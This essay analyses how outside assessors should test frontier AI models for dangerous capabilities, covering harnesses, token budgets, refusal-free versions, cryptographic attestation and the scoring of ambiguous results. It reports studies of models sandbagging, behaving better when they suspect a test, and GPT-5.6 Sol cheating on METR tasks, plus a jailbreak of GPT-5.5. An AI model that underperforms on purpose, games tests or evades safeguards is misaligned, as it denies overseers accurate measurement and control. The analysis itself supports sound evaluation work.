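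### What the assessor doesn't know

An outsider may pick the wrong checkpoint, or pick the right one and use it badly. For example, when METR tested o1 with a simple harness, o1 seemed to do worse than a model already public. After METR adapted the harness, o1 performed about as well as people who had two hours for each task. Even then, METR estimated that around 70% of the remaining failures were probably spurious, for instance because the model misused its tools. OpenAI had not told METR which formats it had trained o1 to use for tool calls.

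This argument supports making the developer share what it knows, but only weakly supports letting it choose. The developer can annotate the list and explain how to run each version, as OpenAI later did when it gave METR a setup guide for GPT-5.6 Sol. It can also nominate the checkpoint it considers most capable, provided the assessor tests that checkpoint in addition to its own picks. If the nominated checkpoint scores well below one of the assessor's picks, the developer will need to explain why.

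The assessor's own discretion is harder to deal with. An assessor might choose a dramatic version of the model to attract attention. It might also be tempted to avoid upsetting the developer, and METR's remarks about working relationships show that this temptation is real even for an organisation that accepts no payment for its assessments.

Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that assessors should publish as much of their evidence as they can, partly so that outside scientists can judge the assessors. Cotra, who works at METR, thinks this would make it harder for AI companies to get away with hiring overly friendly assessors. Redactions limit how much assessors can publish, as METR found at Anthropic.

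An assessor can justify its choice of version without revealing much, however. It can register its selection method before it sees the list of versions and choose some of them at random. Afterwards it can publish a reason such as "the two highest scorers on the screening test, plus three drawn at random", which does not help a competitor.

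## Who should choose the tools, budget and safeguards used in the test?

An assessor can have the right version of Heron and still get a misleadingly low score, because the score also depends on the harness, how many tokens the model may use, and whether it refuses the tasks. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), a guide for outside assessors, treats an avoidably weak setup as a failure of measurement and gives two examples from hacking tests.

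### What the budget and the harness change

According to OpenAI, for example, performance improved by up to 59% when the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) raised the token budget from 10 million to 100 million, and it was still rising at 100 million. AISI ran the tests on its cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks without active defenders. It counts how many steps of an attack a model completes, out of 32 on its main range, so the 59% presumably refers to additional steps rather than additional successful attacks.

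Even so, a capability may appear only if the budget is large enough. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no model completed the main range with fewer than 30 million tokens. An assessor who stopped at 10 million would have concluded that no model could carry out the whole attack.

OpenAI's other example is *context compaction*. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, and the record of its commands and their results outgrows that limit during a long attack. With compaction, the harness replaces the older part of the record with a summary so that the model can continue. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.5 did better on the company's own cyber ranges with compaction, but it shows the size of the improvement only in a chart. In the GPT-5.5 system card, OpenAI reports that the model passed 14 of 15 ranges, counting a range as passed if the model succeeded in at least one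 of 16 attempts. Those results don't separate runs with compaction from runs without it.

A developer's own harness is not always better. METR (2026) compared its general-purpose harnesses with OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code by measuring how long a task each model could complete with each harness. When METR repeatedly resampled the results, Claude Code beat METR's harness in 50.7% of samples with Opus 4.5, and Codex did so in only 14.5% with GPT-5. Neither difference was statistically significant. These models are now old, and METR conceded that the version of GPT-5 specialised for Codex might have done better in it. In METR's preliminary results, Opus 4.5 also did better with one of METR's two harnesses and GPT-5 with the other, so a harness that suits one model may reduce another's performance.

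The effect of the budget varies just as much from test to test. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) ran six models on five tests outside cybersecurity, with compaction and up to 999 chances to submit an answer. The table gives the average gain over the budget that published evaluations typically use, or over the highest of those budgets where evaluations differ.

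| Test | Typical budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (software) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

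Scores on the software tests rose little with larger budgets because the usual budgets were already large. HealthBench scores also rose little, even with a budget more than 600 times as large, perhaps because a model can't check medical advice the way it can check code. The FrontierMath figure is based on only 12 problems and differed greatly between models.

Hacking is among the areas where the token budget matters most. All ten models that AISI tested on a set of 71 hacking tasks were still improving at 50 million tokens. Heron's plan allows 2 million per attempt, which now looks far too low. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when given at least 10 million tokens. The same share of Heron's test would be 16 tasks, and solving them reliably would raise Heron's score from 57% to 65%.

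Refusals lower a score more directly. If Heron can solve 63.4% of the tasks but refuses one in ten regardless of difficulty, it will score about 57% and appear to be below the threshold.

### Fixed settings or free ones

A standard that fixes the harness and budget stops anyone from trying several setups and reporting only the one they like. It also makes models easier to compare. AISI took this approach in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, which estimates the length of the longest hacking task, in human expert time, that a model can complete with 80% reliability. AISI gave every model a simple harness and 2.5 million tokens per task. It acknowledges that this setup understates what the models can do, but without the token limit the newest models succeeded too often for it to calculate that length.

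Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increases AISI's estimate for the best models from about two hours to 14. The longest task in the set takes 12 hours, so the higher figure is probably an extrapolation. Although every model worked under the same conditions, the fixed budget hid part of the progress that AISI wanted to track, because newer models make better use of extra tokens. Over the past year, the trend is about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million.

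Assessors who choose the settings themselves can adapt them to each new model. But two assessors may then report different scores for the same model, and a reader can't easily tell whether the difference came from skill, effort or a preference for one result. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) partly addresses this problem by recommending always scoring answers in the same way, while letting prompts and settings vary if the aim is to find out what a model can do. OpenAI similarly distinguishes between comparing models and testing one at its strongest. A dangerous capability threshold concerns the model at its strongest, which favours adapting the settings.

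### Advice from the developer

Even if the assessor has the final say, the developer can influence the settings through its advice. OpenAI gives assessors guidance on getting the most out of its models and asks them to treat Codex as a "common floor" by running at least a baseline test in it.

There is a good case for this request. OpenAI knows which tool formats its models expect, whereas METR had to adapt its harness to o1 by trial and error. Many customers use Codex, so a test in it resembles real use, and anyone can inspect its code. Codex also helped AISI's experts test GPT-5.5's safeguards by letting them build a custom harness that applied the same jailbreak to every request.

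In practice, however, an assessor with two weeks and a ready-made harness may never build a better one, and METR's results give little reason to think that Codex brings out the most in a model working alone. METR noticed that GPT-5 often ended its runs in Codex by offering further help to a user who did not exist, possibly because people normally use the harness interactively. OpenAI could also change Codex between assessments or leave its most effective techniques out of the guidance. There is no sign that it has done either, but an assessor would struggle to notice.

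OpenAI also suggests Codex as a shared harness for comparing coding agents from different companies. This suggestion is harder to defend, because OpenAI optimised Codex for its own models. A rival's model could look less dangerous than it is because the harness doesn't suit it.

As with checkpoints, a regulator could require the developer to give advice without requiring the assessor to follow it. Before the test, the developer would hand over its guidance, its highest score and the setup that produced that score. An assessor that scored much lower would know that something was wrong with its own setup. If the assessor scored much higher, the developer would have to explain why its elicitation had been so weak. Advice need not replace the assessor's judgement. OpenAI gave METR a Codex guide for GPT-5.6 Sol, and METR still reported results from its own ReAct harness.

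### Versions that don't refuse

Assessors ask for versions without refusals so that they can separate what a model can do from what its safeguards prevent. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI gave both AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, one version like the launch model and another that refused fewer hacking requests. The American experts used the first version and turned to the second when the first refused a request. This let them see where the safeguards intervened and what the model could have done without them.

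The ordinary version still needs testing to show how well its safeguards work. AISI's experts found one method that made GPT-5.5 produce forbidden hacking content for all the malicious requests OpenAI supplied. A low score that depended on refusals would therefore have offered little reassurance.

According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), the company uses additional training to create versions that answer every request. Such a version could therefore differ from the released model in other ways. An assessor can check for this by giving both versions harmless programming tasks and comparing the scores.

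### What reasoning traces reveal

A *reasoning trace*, the text a model writes for itself while working on a task, can help an assessor find out why the model failed. Heron's score would be the same whether it ran out of tokens, misunderstood the task or did badly on purpose, which researchers call *sandbagging*.

Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, gave GPT-5.5 a reason to sandbag by suggesting that high scores might block its release or cause developers to remove some of its knowledge. On one of these tests, the model still answered 99.6% of questions correctly. But in 52% of cases its traces showed clear signs that it suspected an alignment test, compared with none when it had no reason to sandbag. The high score is therefore weaker evidence of honesty than it seems.

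Such suspicions can change a model's behaviour. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers edited the reasoning traces of OpenAI's o3. Removing the model's thoughts about being tested raised its rate of covert misbehaviour from 13.2% to 24.2%, while inserting such thoughts lowered the rate from 24.5% to 18.6%. The experiment measured honesty, not hacking skill, but a model that behaves better when it suspects it is being tested might also hide a skill.

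Traces won't expose every case, because a model can suspect it is being tested without writing that down. When Anthropic examined the internal activity of its model Mythos Preview, it found unwritten signs of suspicion in 6.5% of cases and written signs in 0.8%. Apollo therefore wants assessors to see this internal activity too, and to have the same kinds of access as the developer's own testers. Apollo carries out such assessments, so it has an interest in wider access. But if a developer needed certain data to trust its own result, it can hardly expect an outside assessor to trust that result without the same data.

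### A minimum setup with freedom above it

A regulator could require a minimum setup for every model, registered in the assessment plan, and let the assessor try any other setup within a stated budget. The assessor would have to report every setup it tried and base the decision on the strongest valid result.

Suppose Heron scores 57% with the minimum setup, and the assessor then tries ten other setups. Readers can still compare the 57% with other models' scores on the minimum setup. The developer also has less to gain from lobbying for a weak minimum, since a better setup can override it. When the minimum becomes outdated, the assessor can replace it and retest some older models, much as METR did when it changed its tasks and software.

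If the assessor takes the strongest of ten independent test results, a model one standard deviation below the threshold again has an 82% chance of causing a false alarm. The assessor should therefore use practice tasks to pick the best setup, then run it once on the 200 reserved tasks. The decision would then depend on the higher of only two scores, from the minimum setup and the chosen setup. The chance of a false alarm would fall to between 16% and 29%, depending on how strongly the two scores are correlated.

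The plan also has to define a valid result, including what feedback the model gets, which answer counts, and how to treat successes that involve cheating. When McFadyen and colleagues let models resubmit answers to Humanity's Last Exam, scores rose by 25.2 points if the models learned whether each answer was correct and by 9.3 points if they did not. A hacker gets such feedback naturally, because a break-in either works or fails. A novice trying to grow a virus often has nobody to confirm that an instruction is right, so giving the model that feedback in a biology test could exaggerate the danger. McFadyen and colleagues gave credit if any submission was correct, but in the runs without feedback, counting only the first or last submission lowered scores on most tests.

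The budget is the hardest part to set. AISI is trying to define "minimum informative budgets" by checking when more tokens stop helping models solve harder tasks. On its hacking tasks, that point is above 50 million tokens. Giving Heron 50 million tokens for each of its 1,000 attempts could take 50 billion, 25 times as many as Heron's plan allows. The assessor could use fewer by ending the test once the estimate is precise enough, but the plan would have to fix that stopping rule too.

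It may be better to base the budget on what an attacker could afford. OpenAI recommends reporting the expected cost of each success where possible. If an attempt costs $100 and works one time in 20, a success costs about $2,000, which a small criminal group could easily pay even though the model's score is only 5%. A budget in dollars would also stay realistic for longer than one in tokens, because attackers and assessors can both buy more tokens as prices fall. If the score is still rising when the budget runs out, the assessor should report it as a lower bound.

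The compromise doesn't ensure that assessors use their freedom well. An assessor that gives up after two days of elicitation will report little more than the minimum score. Publishing the hours and tokens used would reveal a lack of effort but not of skill. A regulator could occasionally give the same model to a second assessor and compare their results.

Contracts may also prevent an assessor from reporting every setup. The contract excerpts that OpenAI published in November 2025 make the outputs of unreleased models confidential and require assessors to get written approval before publishing work based on them. Developers rarely release a version without refusals, so its results, which matter most, could remain confidential after the ordinary model goes on sale. METR informally understood that OpenAI would review its GPT-5.6 Sol report only for confidential information, but METR acknowledged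 that OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on such information. A regulator would need to receive the full list of setups and scores directly from the assessor, even if the developer keeps some of them from the public.

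## Can cryptography show that the tested model is the deployed one?

An assessor can choose the strongest version of Heron, test it with a good harness, and still learn little about the model that customers use. The developer could release a different version, or change the released one a week later, and still call it Heron.

### What a model's name refers to

A model's name refers to a service with many parts. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2026) lists the weights, the system prompt (standing instructions the company adds to every conversation), document search, misuse filters, settings, serving software and hardware. Companies update these parts on separate schedules, often without changing the name. In April 2025, for example, an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o unusually eager to agree with users. OpenAI reversed it within four days, but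 the name never changed, so researchers who had tested GPT-4o shortly before the update could not tell whether their findings still applied.

OpenAI also offers dated names, such as gpt-4o-2024-08-06, for versions that should stay fixed. In one of its interfaces, each answer comes with a "system fingerprint", a short code meant to identify the configuration that produced it. To check how stable this code was, Ristea and Mavroudis collected 69,600 fingerprints between 11 March and 10 May 2026, 11,600 for each of six model names. They used the same prompt, settings and account every time, so any variation came from OpenAI's side.

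The answers given under each model name had between 37 and 223 different fingerprints, and the most common one accounted for only 7.2% to 18.8% of them. Dated names were only somewhat more consistent than undated ones. For example, the dated version of gpt-4.1 had 163 fingerprints, compared with 223 for the undated version.

The fingerprint can change with the hardware or serving software even if the weights stay the same, and OpenAI has not published exactly what it covers. The model with 37 fingerprints was a version from May 2024, and OpenAI is much more likely to have moved an old model between different machines than to have retrained it 37 times in two months. The study therefore shows that the fingerprint is useless for identifying a model, but not that the dated models behaved differently from week to week. OpenAI has since deprecated the fingerprint, and its newer interface leaves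 it out.

### Published hashes

The simplest alternative uses the same kind of hash that can lock an assessment plan. The assessor computes a hash of Heron's weights during the test and publishes it. After the release, an inspector hashes the weights on the company's servers and checks that the two hashes match.

Anyone can do the second step if the company lets the public download the model, so a published hash would have exposed the Llama 4 Maverick mismatch on the day of release. Heron's weights are secret, so outsiders would have to trust the inspector. If the company computed both hashes itself, it could hash the tested file twice and run a different one. Even an honest inspector learns only that the right file is on the server, not that the server uses it to answer customers. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, note that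 comparing hashes needs no special hardware but is easier to fake without it.

### Attestation from protected hardware

A *trusted execution environment* is a part of a computer that its owner cannot read or alter while a program runs in it. When the environment starts, the chip hashes the software loaded into it. That software then loads Heron's weights and hashes them too. The chip puts both hashes into a statement and signs it with a secret key built into the hardware. The signed statement is called an *attestation*.

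*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) describes three checks for anyone who receives an attestation. The signature must trace back to the chip's manufacturer, the hashes must match a list the recipient trusts, and the attestation must contain a random number the recipient has just sent. Without that number, the company could reuse an old attestation from a machine that has since changed.

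If an attestation passes all three checks, the recipient can tell which software and model a machine is running without seeing the weights. The recipient has to trust the manufacturer and whoever reviewed the software. The review matters because if the approved program forwards difficult questions to another model, the chip will still correctly attest that the approved program is running.

### How Attestable Audits links a test to a conversation

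*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that uses attestations to link a model's test results to its later conversations. The system has three stages, each run in a fresh protected environment.

The first stage, *preparation*, is optional and lets the developer compress its model. The environment creates a pair of encryption keys and publishes an attestation showing that the public key came from approved software. The developer checks the attestation and encrypts the model so that only this environment can open it. The software decrypts the model, compresses it and hashes both versions. It then publishes a second attestation in a public log, linking the hash of the full model to the hash of the compressed one.

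In the *audit*, the developer uploads the encrypted model and the assessor uploads its encrypted test code and questions. Neither sees the other's material. The software runs the test in a sealed-off area, so that neither the model nor the test code can tamper with anything else, and releases a single overall score. The attestation links the hashes of the model and the test to that score. The paper's pseudocode signs only the two hashes at this step, so anyone building the system should include the score in the signed statement.

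In the *user session*, the software downloads the earlier attestations, loads the developer's model, and stops if the model's hash does not match the expected one. The user then sends an encrypted prompt and receives the answer with a new attestation, which links the model, the prompt, the answer and the audit score. If the answer is dangerous, the user can later prove to a regulator that the audited model produced it.

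This design would also hide the test's tasks from the developer, so the assessor would not need new ones for every assessment. But the assessor would receive only one number, so it couldn't read the model's reasoning traces or find out which attempts failed because a computer crashed. A system for dangerous capability tests would have to release those records to the assessor, and the developer would have to agree to that.

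The preparation stage is a greater concern because it lets a developer have the compressed model audited and then offer users the full one, on the grounds that the two are closely related. In the prototype, the compressed model answered 51.4% of exam questions correctly, while the uncompressed model answered 58.9% correctly. Part of the gap came from a difference in how much text the two setups could handle, but a gap of that size would take Heron from 63.4% to below the 60% threshold. For a dangerous capability, the assessor should test the full model.

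### What the prototype cost

Schnabl and colleagues ran an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, a small model by current standards, in Amazon's protected environments. These run on ordinary processors, which are much slower than the graphics chips (GPUs) that normally run AI models.

| Setup | Tokens per second | Cost per 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Protected environment, four processor cores | 1.84 | $5.80 |
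| Four processor cores without protection | 2.04 | $2.61 |
| GPU without protection | 202 | $0.12 |

By these figures, the protected environment cost about 48 times as much as the GPU, but Schnabl and colleagues give 21.7 times in their introduction and conclusion. Their number matches the cost ratio for the unprotected processor ($2.61 divided by $0.12), so it seems to include the added cost of not using a GPU but not the cost of protection. Protection multiplied the cost by another 2.2, mainly because Amazon's system required renting a larger machine, and 21.7 times 2.2 is about 48.

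Heron's test can use up to 2 billion tokens. At the prototype's rates, that would cost up to $116,000 and take one machine 34 years, even if Heron were as small as the model in the experiment. The prototype shows that the three stages work together, but nobody could use it to assess a leading model.

### Protected GPUs

Schnabl and colleagues expected that GPUs with built-in protection would reduce the overhead to as little as five times. Later studies measured much smaller overheads. Chrapek, Copik and Mettaz (2025) found in *Confidential LLM Inference* that turning on protection reduced the output of Nvidia's H100 chips by 4–8%, and by less when the chips handled more text at once. Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026) measured a larger penalty on the same type of chip in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*. Their two models produced 17.7% and 21.1% more tokens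 with protection off, and answers took 21% to 27% longer with it on. They had disabled Secure Boot, which checks the software that starts the machine, so their security setup was incomplete.

Asad and Grunseid (2026) report the most useful results for large models in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*. They ran a model with 229 billion parameters on Nvidia's newer B200 chips, with and without protection on the same machine. Protection reduced output by about 1.5% with four chips and 3% with eight. With standard software not adjusted for protected mode, the loss could reach 30–40%.

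Asad and Grunseid traced much of this difference to the instructions that the main processor sends to the GPU. In protected mode, encrypting each instruction adds about 12 microseconds. In a simplified test, producing one round of tokens took about 181 instructions. Protected mode took 2.41 times as long as normal mode when the instructions were sent one by one, but only 1.04 times as long when they were recorded once and sent as a single package. A company can therefore avoid most of the slowdown by changing its software.

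Both researchers work at Confidential.ai and may have an interest in a low figure, but comparing the same machine with protection on and off is a sound method. They did not measure the time added by attestation itself or by starting the protected machine. *EnclaveX* (2026), which describes a system that adds attestation to protected GPUs, reports that attestation caused no additional slowdown once an 8-billion-parameter model was running on one H200 chip, because the attestation software does not interfere with the model's work.

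The B200 results also show that protected mode can now work across several GPUs. When Scher and Thiergart wrote their report in 2024, the H100's protected mode worked with only one GPU at a time, which ruled out most leading models. Eight B200s can hold a much larger model, though Asad and Grunseid didn't test a model spread over several machines.

Some companies already sell or plan services of this kind. According to Bicakci, Microsoft offers one that runs language models in protected environments and publishes which versions of the model, software and system prompt it has approved, and Anthropic has published its own design. These services exist mainly to keep customers' data private. No developer seems to have used attestations to connect a dangerous capability assessment to the model it sells. Ristea and Mavroudis point out that doing so at commercial scale would need a system for managing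 signing keys, and AI companies do not yet have one. An assessor could start sooner with a single test and a sample of the company's servers.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A *zero-knowledge proof* lets a company show that it carried out a calculation correctly without revealing the secret numbers in it, which for an AI model are the weights. The evidence is mathematical, so nobody has to trust a chip manufacturer.

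*Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) presents a system that works for many kinds of model. The company converts its model into a long list of arithmetic conditions that a correct calculation must satisfy. The system uses these conditions to produce a large key for making proofs and a small key for checking them. The company runs the test as usual, then makes a proof for each answer. Each proof includes a hash of the weights, so anyone with the small key can check that the same model gave all the answers.

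A customer or regulator who later doubts an answer can challenge the company to prove that the answer came from weights with the same hash. The company can respond to customers immediately and make the proof afterwards, an approach South and colleagues call "predict, then prove". Challenging a random sample of answers can limit the computation needed. If the company used a different model for 5% of its answers, 60 random challenges would have about a 95% chance of catching at least one of them.

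The difficulty is that proofs are slow to make. South and colleagues needed 46 minutes to prove one step of a language model with only 250,000 parameters, and the key for making the proof took up 219 gigabytes. Checking the proof took less than three seconds.

Specialised systems are much faster. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) reports that one of them, zkLLM, needs around 15 minutes to prove one call to a model with 13 billion parameters. That is still too slow for Heron. If each of the 1,000 attempts in its test called the model 100 times, proving every call one after another would take nearly three years. Anchuri and colleagues say that making such a proof typically takes at least 1,000 times as much work as the original calculation.

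One proposed check is faster but gives up some certainty. The company commits to a record of every intermediate value in the calculation, and the verifier picks a random path from the answer back to the prompt and checks the arithmetic along it. This takes the company milliseconds instead of minutes. In experiments with image classifiers and a 7-billion-parameter language model, the check always distinguished models that behaved very differently.

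But any substitute Heron's developer used would probably be the same model with a little more training, rather than a very different model. It might answer most questions identically and be better only at hacking, and the check isn't designed to catch such a small change. The check also reveals some of the model's weights and intermediate values to the verifier, so it isn't a zero-knowledge proof and a company might refuse it.

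### Comparing behaviour from outside

An assessor can also look for changes without the company's help. During the assessment, it asks Heron a fixed set of questions and stores the answers. After the release, it asks the same questions many times through an ordinary customer account and tests whether the answers differ from the stored ones by more than chance would explain.

Comparing answers to set questions works well for telling different models apart. Ristea and Mavroudis cite a tool called LLMmap that can distinguish 42 models and versions with over 95% accuracy by asking eight questions. Detecting a small change to one model is harder because differences in hardware and serving software also affect the answers. A sensitive comparison will flag some unchanged models as different, but making it more tolerant may cause it to miss a short round of extra training.

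A company that recognises the questions could also train a new version to answer them as the old one did. Ristea and Mavroudis suggest using a public set of questions, so that anyone can repeat the check, and a private set that the assessor changes regularly. If the answers to the private questions change while the answers to the public ones stay the same, the company may have adapted its model to the public set. The assessor should also spread its requests over many accounts and locations so that they look like normal use.

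The most direct comparison for Heron would be to repeat the hacking test. Suppose the tested model solves 57% of tasks and the released one solves 65%. The assessor would need to try each version on about 580 separate tasks, nearly three times as many as the standard contains, to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. The released model's filters would also block many of the requests. An assessor working from outside may be able to measure only harmless skills, such as ordinary programming, and would have to guess whether hacking ability had changed along with them.

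| Method | What it can establish | Whom one must trust | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published hash | Two files contain the same weights | Whoever computes the hashes | The servers may use another file |
| Attestation | A machine is running approved software with a particular model | The chip's manufacturer and the software's reviewers | Broken hardware, and machines that nobody checks |
| Zero-knowledge proof | A particular answer came from particular weights | The designers of the proof system | Far too slow for large models |
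| Behavioural comparison | The released model probably has or has not changed | Whoever runs the comparison | Cannot prove identity, and the company can prepare for it |

Of the four methods, only attestation offers strong evidence with tolerable overhead for a large secret model. Behavioural comparison is a useful addition because it can start immediately and does not depend on the same hardware.

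### The same weights in a different service

Two services can run the same weights and still behave differently, because the system prompt, filters, tools and settings also shape what users get. An attestation covers this whole *deployed configuration* only if the approved software hashes those components as well as the weights.

The company could also route some customers to servers that aren't attested. For example, it could run Heron on 100 attested servers and a stronger version on ten unattested ones. Every attestation from the 100 would still be genuine. Customers could refuse to use a server without an attestation, but few would check.

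South and colleagues, like most others who work on these methods, have in mind a company that secretly saves money by serving a worse model than it advertised. Customers have a good reason to catch that. With dangerous capabilities, the concern is that the company serves a *more* capable model than the one the assessor tested. Customers have no reason to complain about a better product, and attackers have even less. A regulator or assessor therefore has to do the checking, using accounts that the company can't identify as theirs.

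Finding every copy of a model is much harder than checking one copy. Scher and Thiergart think the most promising approach is to keep a model's weights in a small number of closely monitored locations, secured so that even the company's own staff can't move the weights elsewhere. This would also cover models that only employees use, which an outsider with a customer account can't reach.

### Hardware that the developer controls

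Companies usually rent protected environments to keep a cloud provider from looking at their data. In an assessment, though, the party under suspicion may own the machine. Heron's developer could have months of unsupervised access to the hardware, and its staff may know that hardware well. If they extracted a chip's secret key, they could sign an attestation for any model they liked.

Researchers have broken several protected environments. Schnabl and colleagues cite attacks that used malicious interrupts (signals that make a processor stop and do something else) and others that exploited how a computer assigns memory addresses. Scher and Thiergart say that Nvidia did not design its protected mode to withstand advanced physical attacks, and they doubt that existing chips would stop a determined government. A company that wants to avoid the cost of safeguards is a weaker opponent than a government,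 and it would risk severe penalties if caught tampering with a chip.

Attestations identify the software that starts the environment, so a verifier can reject versions with known flaws. A regulator could also require the developer to rent the machines from an independent cloud provider, so that the developer has no physical access to them. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the audit on hardware from several manufacturers, so that a sceptic can choose which one to trust. Using several systems makes a false result harder to produce but a leak more likely, because a flaw in any one of them could expose the weights or the test questions.

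Attestations rely on digital signatures. In December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the algorithms, so it is unclear whether the weaknesses affect the signatures used in attestations. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the US government's newer post-quantum standards. The prototype by Schnabl and colleagues uses older algorithms, but a real system could use post-quantum ones instead.

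### A verified model and a bad test

An attestation can prove that Heron scored 30% with a harness that allows one guess per task, but it doesn't correct for the weak harness. South and colleagues acknowledge that a verified evaluation is "only as useful as the evaluation itself". Bicakci similarly argues that an attestation can show which model and scoring rules an agency used to assess grant applications, but not whether its decision was fair.

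A cryptographic proof might make matters worse if it makes a weak test seem authoritative. Readers who see that a result is "verified" may not ask what was verified. The attested record should therefore include the harness, the token budget and the number of attempts, so that critics can at least see how weak the test was.

### Which changes should break the match?

A hash can't show whether a change is trivial or important. For gpt-4.1, Ristea and Mavroudis found an average of almost four new fingerprints a day. A regulator that treated each one as a new model would receive so many alarms that it would soon ignore them.

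Hashing the weights, system prompt, filters, tools and serving software separately would help a verifier see which part has changed. Whether the change matters depends on what the assessment was meant to show. A *capability result* concerns what the model can do at its best, and a *safeguard result* concerns how well the service stops people from using that ability. The table assumes that the assessor used its own prompts and no filters when testing the full model's capability.

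| Change after the test | Does the capability result still apply? | Does the safeguard result still apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Moving to other servers of an approved type | Yes | Yes |
| Changing the system prompt | Usually | No |
| Loosening a filter | Yes | No |
| Compressing the model | Usually, since compression rarely adds ability | Not necessarily |
| Adding a tool | Only if the assessor's harness had a similar one | No |
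| Training the model further | No | No |

A security repair to the serving software belongs with the first row. The company should be able to install it immediately and have someone review it afterwards, because delaying repairs would make the service less safe. The reviewer would then add the new software's hash to the approved list.

Further training is the difficult case, since companies routinely make small corrections after an assessment, as OpenAI did with o1. Scher and Thiergart suggest that a secure record of changes could show whether two models differ by only a small number of modifications, and that a regulator could limit how far a model may change before release. The limit would be hard to set, because neither the amount of training nor the size of the change in the weights reliably indicates danger. A short round of training on hacking problems could matter more than a long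 one on politeness, so the regulator would also need to know what the company trained the model on.

A record of this kind is also necessary because OpenAI trains versions without refusals for assessors. Their weights are different, so their hashes will never match the released model's. The assessor therefore needs proof that one version came from the other through the training that the company described.

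Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Trusting What You Cannot See*, developed a method that could supply it, although they designed it for customers who pay a company to fine-tune a model. The company publishes a hash of the original model and trains it on ordinary GPUs. At regular points during training, it saves the state of the calculation and commits to a hash of that state. Afterwards, the customer picks some of the stretches between these points, and a protected processor repeats the calculation for each one. The results only have to agree approximately, because different chips round numbers slightly differently.

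The protected processor handles a small piece of the model at a time, so the method also works for models too large to fit in a protected environment. But the customer checks only a sample. If the company had tampered with one stretch in every 1,000, checking 60 at random would catch it only about 6% of the time. Even a complete check would confirm only how the company made the version without refusals, so the assessor would still need to compare the two versions on harmless tasks.

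## What should be decided in advance about ambiguous results?

In June 2026, METR tried to estimate the *50% time horizon* of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. This is the length of task (in human expert time) that the model should complete half the time. In some runs the model had cheated, either by exploiting flaws in the test or by using methods the task did not allow. METR got three very different estimates from the same runs, depending on how it treated the ones with cheating.

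| Treatment of the cheating runs | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | – |

A 95% confidence interval comes from a method whose intervals contain the true value 95% of the time. The interval for the 71-hour estimate runs from less than two working days to more than five years of full-time work, so it rules out very little.

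Each treatment of cheating runs is defensible. Counting them as failures makes sense because a model that cheats has not shown that it can do the task. Counting them as successes makes sense because the model might have found an honest solution if it had tried, and a real attacker would not care about the rules. Discarding the runs left METR with no data on several of its most informative long tasks, although it appears neutral.

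METR's standing rule is to count cheating as failure. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR runs each task six times, flags suspicious runs automatically and by hand, and has several people review them. Under this rule, METR could have reported only a time horizon of 11.3 hours for Sol. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that this figure would have put Sol roughly level with the older Claude Opus 4.6.

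METR wrote that it considered none of the three figures robust, because the result depended too heavily on how well it had detected the cheating. It had caught Sol cheating more often than any public model it had tested in the same harness. METR also considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable with these tasks, and even the lowest estimate has an interval extending well past 16 hours.

The intervals also leave out some of the uncertainty. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzes METR's data. Allowing for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people widened the intervals by 14%, and a systematic error in those human times could move the estimates by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the capabilities that matter for AI research are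 also getting harder to measure.

METR still concluded that Sol did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement, because other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities persuaded it that Sol was not far ahead of existing models. This is reasonable, but relying on the trend means assuming that Sol was not a sudden leap, which is one of the things a test should check. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) claims that none of the GPT-5.6 models reaches even the lower High threshold for self-improvement, a threshold that METR's summary does not address.

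Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of tasks that models carry out at a command line, also gives zero for a run that exploits a loophole. This suits a leaderboard, where companies should gain nothing from cheating. In a dangerous capability test, the same rule could make a model that often cheats look safer than an equally capable one that doesn't. METR had fixed its scoring rule in advance, but the rule didn't specify when METR should stop trusting the score.

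### Cleared, exceeded or inconclusive

Under a *three-way rule*, the model is cleared if the whole confidence interval lies below the threshold, and it has exceeded the threshold if the whole interval lies above it. If the interval includes the threshold, the result is inconclusive.

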